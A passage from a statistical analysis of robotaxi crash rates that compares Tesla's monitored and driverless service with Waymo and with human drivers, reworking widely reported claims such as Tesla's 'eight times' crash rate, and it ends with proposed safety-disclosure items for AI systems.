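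Four cities are too few to test whether the similarity scores improve the model's predictions. When the model predicted each city from the other three, partial pooling did far better than giving every city the same rate, but the similarity scores added no detectable improvement. In simulations where the similarity scores were correct by design, twelve cities with 40 crashes each were enough to show their advantage over a simpler measure of similarity in 80% of trials. Those twelve cities had 480 crashes in total, fewer than the 648 from the four real cities.

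Pooling across software versions is weaker still, because about 99% of the crash records carry the same version label. This affects the model's predictions for new cities. The median predictions are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in the table. The formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version, and the dominant version multiplies the crash rate by an estimated factor of about six. Including that factor gives roughly 4, 6 and 7, which are much more believable.

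Pooling companies' records would be risky for anyone trying to rank the companies. Suppose a new robotaxi company has 10 crashes in its first million miles. If an insurer pooled it with Waymo using the same K, the new company's record would get less than 2% of the weight, and its estimated rate would be 5.7, almost the same as Waymo's average. That may be a sensible starting price if the insurer has good reason to think the two companies' cars are alike, but the insurer would be assuming the similarity that a safety comparison is supposed to test.

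## A full comparison: Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis

In February 2026 several news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crash far more often than human drivers. Tesla had opened the service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from Tesla's filings with NHTSA. According to Grzelewski's *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026), Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles and calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million.

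*By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares that rate with two rates for human drivers. According to Tesla's safety reports, the average driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' rate four times as high. Compared with a figure attributed to NHTSA, one crash per 500,000 miles, the robotaxis' rate is more than eight times as high. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

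A more precise question is whether Tesla's Austin robotaxis, with a monitor on board, had more police-reportable crashes per mile up to mid-January 2026 than people driving in the same city.

### Where the 800,000 miles come from

Tesla publishes its robotaxi mileage as a line on a chart, so outsiders have to estimate it by eye. In January, Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the total at about 500,000 miles by November 2025. The February calculation used 700,000 for the same month. With the 9 crashes known by then, the rate is 18 crashes per million miles using the first estimate and 13 using the second.

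The last 100,000 miles are an extrapolation to mid-January, when the fleet was growing quickly. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) says that paid robotaxi miles nearly doubled from one quarter to the next, so a projection at the old pace could be too low.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) labels the chart "Cumulative Paid Robotaxi Miles" but doesn't list the cities it includes, so it may also count miles from Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, where a driver sits at the wheel and supervises a Level 2 system. Those miles can be a large part of the total. *Full transcript* (2025), a record of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, gives 1.25 million miles for Austin and the Bay Area together, while ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* gives 250,000 for Austin alone. If the chart includes the Bay Area, the denominator contains miles whose crashes could not be among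 the 14, because Tesla would report them as Level 2 crashes.

Counting only paid miles has the opposite effect because it leaves out miles driven without passengers. At least two of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. The second and third rows of this table use invented shares to show how much the result could change.

| What the 800,000 miles might be | Austin miles | Crashes per million miles |
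| --- | --- | --- |
| All driving in Austin | 800,000 | 17.5 |
| Paid Austin miles, with another third of all driving done empty | 1,200,000 | 11.7 |
| Paid miles in both places, half of them in the Bay Area | 400,000 | 35.0 |

### From eight times the human rate to about the same

Even if 800,000 is right, the "eight times" figure compares different things. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national crash-level rate, which counts a collision between two cars once. Tesla's 14 is a vehicle-level count. The human figure also covers the whole country, freeways included, and only crashes that reached the police. Correcting these one at a time gives:

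| Correction | Tesla, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Count crashed vehicles on both sides | 17.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Use Austin's human rate, without freeways | 17.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Keep only police-reportable Tesla crashes (22%) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The last correction accounts for most of the change in the estimate. It uses the share of automated-vehicle crashes that IIHS researchers thought a reasonable person would report to the police, which leaves Tesla with about three crashes. That share was 18% for Waymo and 35% for Cruise. Tesla's rate would be 8% below the human rate with Waymo's share and 78% above it with Cruise's.

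The 22% may be too low for Tesla because it is based on reports from 2021 to 2024. All of Tesla's Austin crashes came after the reporting threshold rose in June 2025, so a larger share of them should be crashes that people would report. If that share were 50%, Tesla's rate would be 8.8 per million, two and a half times the human rate.

The "four times" comparison has a similar problem. Tesla's 14 crashes include a pedicab clipping a mirror and a car backing into a pole at 1 mile per hour, and the human figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles probably doesn't include many crashes like these. Electrek's own estimate of the human rate, with unreported crashes added, is about 5 per million miles. Kusano and colleagues' corrected human rate was 9.7, and recorders in a San Francisco ride-hailing fleet detected 64.9. Tesla's rate of 17.5 is more than three times Electrek's estimate and about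 a quarter of the ride-hailing rate.

### Reading the 14 crashes

In February nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could check how serious the crashes were, because Tesla had blacked out every description as confidential business information. It argued that competitors could use the details to judge its progress. In May 2026 it released them, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* published all of the descriptions up to March. They sort roughly as follows:

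| What happened | February's 14 | All 17 to March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 5 | 7 |
| A car reversed into the moving Tesla | 1 | 1 |
| A dog ran into its path | 1 | 1 |
| The system drove into an object or a parked vehicle | 6 | 6 |
| A remote worker drove the car into an object | 1 | 2 |

Electrek, one of the service's harshest critics, concluded that most of the crashes weren't the automated system's fault, which seems right. The six crashes in the fourth row include one in which the car touched a curb after a puncture. But removing the blameless crashes from Tesla's count would bias the comparison in Tesla's favor, because the human rate also includes crashes in which someone else hit the driver.

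The crash descriptions are now public, so the borrowed 22% is no longer needed. Two of the 14 crashes involved an injury. In one, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was creeping through a slip lane at 2 miles per hour, and the monitor later sought medical attention. (Tesla first reported this crash as property damage only.) In the other, a Tesla hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. A person might also have called the police about three other crashes, in which a city bus sideswiped a Tesla, a car reversed into one and an SUV rolled into one at a red light. The total is therefore 2 to 5 crashes, or 2.5 to 6.3 per million miles, so the estimate of three looks reasonable despite the change in the threshold.

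The three crashes in the February record are too few to show whether the monitored cars were as good as human drivers or worse. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 11 crashes per million miles, or from about a fifth of Austin's human rate to three times that rate.

### Monitors and remote drivers

The monitors make it harder to read the record as favourable to Tesla. ArenaEV says they sit ready to stop the car at any moment, and that Tesla has not said how often they did. Waymo's test drivers in Phoenix prevented 59% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. If Tesla's monitors prevented the same share of crashes, its rate of 3.8 police-reportable crashes per million miles would have been 9.3 without them. They probably prevented a smaller share, since a person in the passenger seat can't steer.

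Tesla's remote workers have the opposite effect, because some of them caused crashes. In the fence crash, the automated system had stopped and wouldn't move, so the monitor asked for help, and a remote worker took over and drove up a curb. In January 2026, another remote worker drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, found five such crashes in the federal files up to September. Tesla reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged", and for two of them it didn't record a remote operator in the driver-type field.

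A passenger choosing a taxi should count these crashes, but someone judging the software should exclude them and note that it had already got stuck in at least four of the five. According to Motorhead, none of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote worker driving at the time of a crash.

### Tesla's latest figures

By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. That leaves about 2.1 million monitored miles. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors. Updating February's calculation with these figures gives about 9 crashes per million miles, down from 17.5. The drop may reflect a real improvement, or the newer mileage total may include more Bay Area driving.

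Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. By the end of September, its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres, or about 2 million miles, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's third-quarter results. Motorhead found 24 driverless crashes over the same period, or about 12 per million miles.

These figures don't give a reliable catch rate for the monitors. With 17.5 crashes per million monitored miles and 12 per million driverless ones, the result would be 1 − 17.5 ÷ 12, or −46%, which would mean that the monitors had caused crashes. More likely, the driverless rate was lower because other things had changed. Tesla had newer software and had expanded to other cities in Texas and Florida, where The Standard says service was often limited to outlying areas.

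Tesla's driverless crash rate seems to have fallen, although with counts this small the fall could be due to chance. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, because August had 9 and September had 6, compared with 3 a month from May to July. But using Tesla's mileage, there were 9 crashes in the first 380,000 miles, or 24 per million, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, or about 9 per million. If the 380,000 miles ran only to the end of June, the rates are 16 and 11.

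Tesla's replies also have problems. In July its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The company had already had several driverless crashes that it was required to report, so the claim depends on what counts as notable. Even zero crashes would be weak evidence of safety, because human drivers in Austin would have had about 1.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same rate would have none 27% of the time.

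*Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) defends the company with federal data from mid-June to mid-July, when the only two incidents were human drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla. This is useful information about the two crashes, but as a safety record it covers only one month and counts only crashes that the Tesla caused. The usual human benchmarks also include crashes that the driver didn't cause.

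The newest headline figure is for the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi that joined the Austin service on 3 September. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives eight crashes in two months. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* explains that only four happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two that injured someone happened in higher-speed trials with a test driver. Without separate mileage for the trials and the taxi service, the eight crashes don't give a meaningful crash rate.

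### One Waymo crash per 98,600 miles

A popular crash figure for Waymo comes from ArenaEV, which divided 125 million driverless miles by 1,267 crashes and got one crash per 98,600 miles, or 10.1 per million miles. ArenaEV compared this with Tesla's 4 crashes in 250,000 miles, or 16 per million.

The mileage covers only driverless operation, but ArenaEV describes the 1,267 as Waymo's crashes "overall". In the IIHS sample, 372 of Waymo's 488 incidents, or 76%, happened with no human driver on board. If the same share applies here, about 966 of the 1,267 happened during driverless operation, and the rate falls to 7.7 per million miles, close to the 7.4 in the IIHS data. If the 1,267 also includes repeat filings on the same crash, the rate could be as low as 4.5.

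The comparison also undercounted Tesla's crashes, this time in Tesla's favour. ArenaEV knew of three crashes in July and one in September, but later files list seven up to the end of September. Over the same 250,000 miles, that is 28 crashes per million miles. Crash reports arrive late, so the most recent months of any crash record tend to look safer than they were.

The method behind the "eight times" claim gives the wrong result for Waymo, so it can't be trusted for Tesla either. It would make Waymo five times as dangerous as human drivers, because it would compare Waymo's one crash per 98,600 miles with one police-reported human crash per 500,000 miles. The IIHS study counted the same kind of crash for both and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

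Waymo makes much the same argument in its own defence. It estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, and 34% of those in Austin, changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo acknowledges that there are no reliable figures for human drivers to compare with these, but with such small changes in speed, many of the 1,267 crashes must have done little damage.

### The two fleets side by side

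Comparing Tesla directly with Waymo avoids the mismatch between company reports and police reports, because both companies file under the same federal order. Waymo's rates in the first two rows of this table come from the insurance-pricing paper's crash counts for June 2025 to April 2026. Waymo's Austin rate is given as a range because its mileage there is uncertain.

| Comparison | Tesla, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Rate ratio |
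| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reported crashes in Austin, Tesla with monitors | 17.5 | 5.7 to 10.2 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| All reported crashes, both driverless, all cities | 12 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Injury crashes, both driverless, all cities | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

The first row compares cars in the same city, under the same reporting rule and over roughly the same dates, but only Tesla's cars had a monitor. The second compares cars with the same supervision in different cities. Tesla's record is worse in both rows. Allowing only for chance, the ratio in the second row could be between about 1.4 and 3.2.

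Tesla's mileage is the weak point of the comparison. If the 2 million driverless miles leave out empty driving, the rate of 12 is too high. The two fleets' rates would be equal if Tesla's cars had driven about 4.3 million miles, which would mean the published total leaves out more than half of them. That much empty driving seems unlikely for a taxi service, but it is possible for a new one that is still positioning and testing its cars. Tesla could settle the question by publishing its total driverless mileage, including empty driving.

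The third row points the other way, but it contains a single Tesla crash, so the true ratio could be anything from almost zero to about four. That crash is probably the one described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later alleged that they had sought medical care. Its federal label, "minor w/ hospitalization", could easily suggest something much worse.

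Tesla's robotaxis had one injury crash in 2 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 6.5 at Waymo's benchmark for Austin, or 3.5 at the national rate for surface streets. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have at most one injury crash about 1% of the time under the Austin benchmark and 13% under the national one. Which benchmark is fairer depends on how difficult Tesla's streets are, and Tesla doesn't publish its mileage by city.

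### What survives of the claims

Waymo's driverless cars almost certainly have fewer injury crashes per mile in Austin than human drivers do. They had about 11 in 21 million miles, compared with the 68 that the human benchmark predicts for that distance. The MIT researcher David Zipper, whom Grzelewski quotes, has written that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. That is a good description of Tesla's robotaxis, but it is too cautious about Waymo's injury crashes.

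The best estimate is that Tesla's robotaxis, with a monitor's help, were about as likely as human drivers to have a crash that people would report to the police. The claim that they crashed eight times as often is very probably false for crashes of this kind.

Tesla's driverless cars probably have more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's, most of them minor. This conclusion would change if Tesla's published mileage omitted most of its driving.

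Tesla's driverless cars may injure people less often than human drivers do, but the evidence is thin. Two million miles is too few to show whether Tesla's cars kill or seriously injure people more or less often than human drivers or Waymo's cars do.

### What operators should publish

Much of this uncertainty comes from facts that Tesla has but doesn't publish. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their miles, fleet size, crash severity, road types and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, such as blocking an emergency vehicle, which crash counts leave out (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed through active school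 zones, and it lists no crashes.

The senators' list covers driving. The table below extends it to any AI system, including diagnostic tools and software agents.

| What to publish | Why a comparison needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Every incident above a stated threshold, with a standard severity code | Readers can apply the same threshold to both systems |
| A short description of each incident | Labels such as "hospitalization" can cover very different events |
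| Total use each month, including idle, empty and unpaid use | The denominator has to cover every situation in which a counted incident could happen |
| Use and incidents by place, type of task and conditions | Analysts can then standardise the two records to the same mix |
| Use and incidents at each supervision level | A supervised record can hide errors that an unsupervised one would show |
| Interventions, and an estimate of how many prevented harm | Without a catch rate, nobody can estimate the unsupervised rate |
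| Who or what was in control before each incident, including remote workers | A person may have caused the incident, or may have taken over too late |
| Cases refused or handed to a person, and what happened next | A system can look safer by doing less |
| The version in use, and the dates of major changes | An old record may describe a system that no longer exists |
| How the operator finds incidents, and what share of use it checks | An operator that looks harder will find more |
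| Rule-breaking and near misses that caused no harm | Serious incidents are too rare to give an early warning |
| Corrections and late additions to earlier reports | Recent months look too safe until all the reports arrive |
| The data, comparator and method behind any safety claim | Outsiders can repeat the calculation and test other assumptions |
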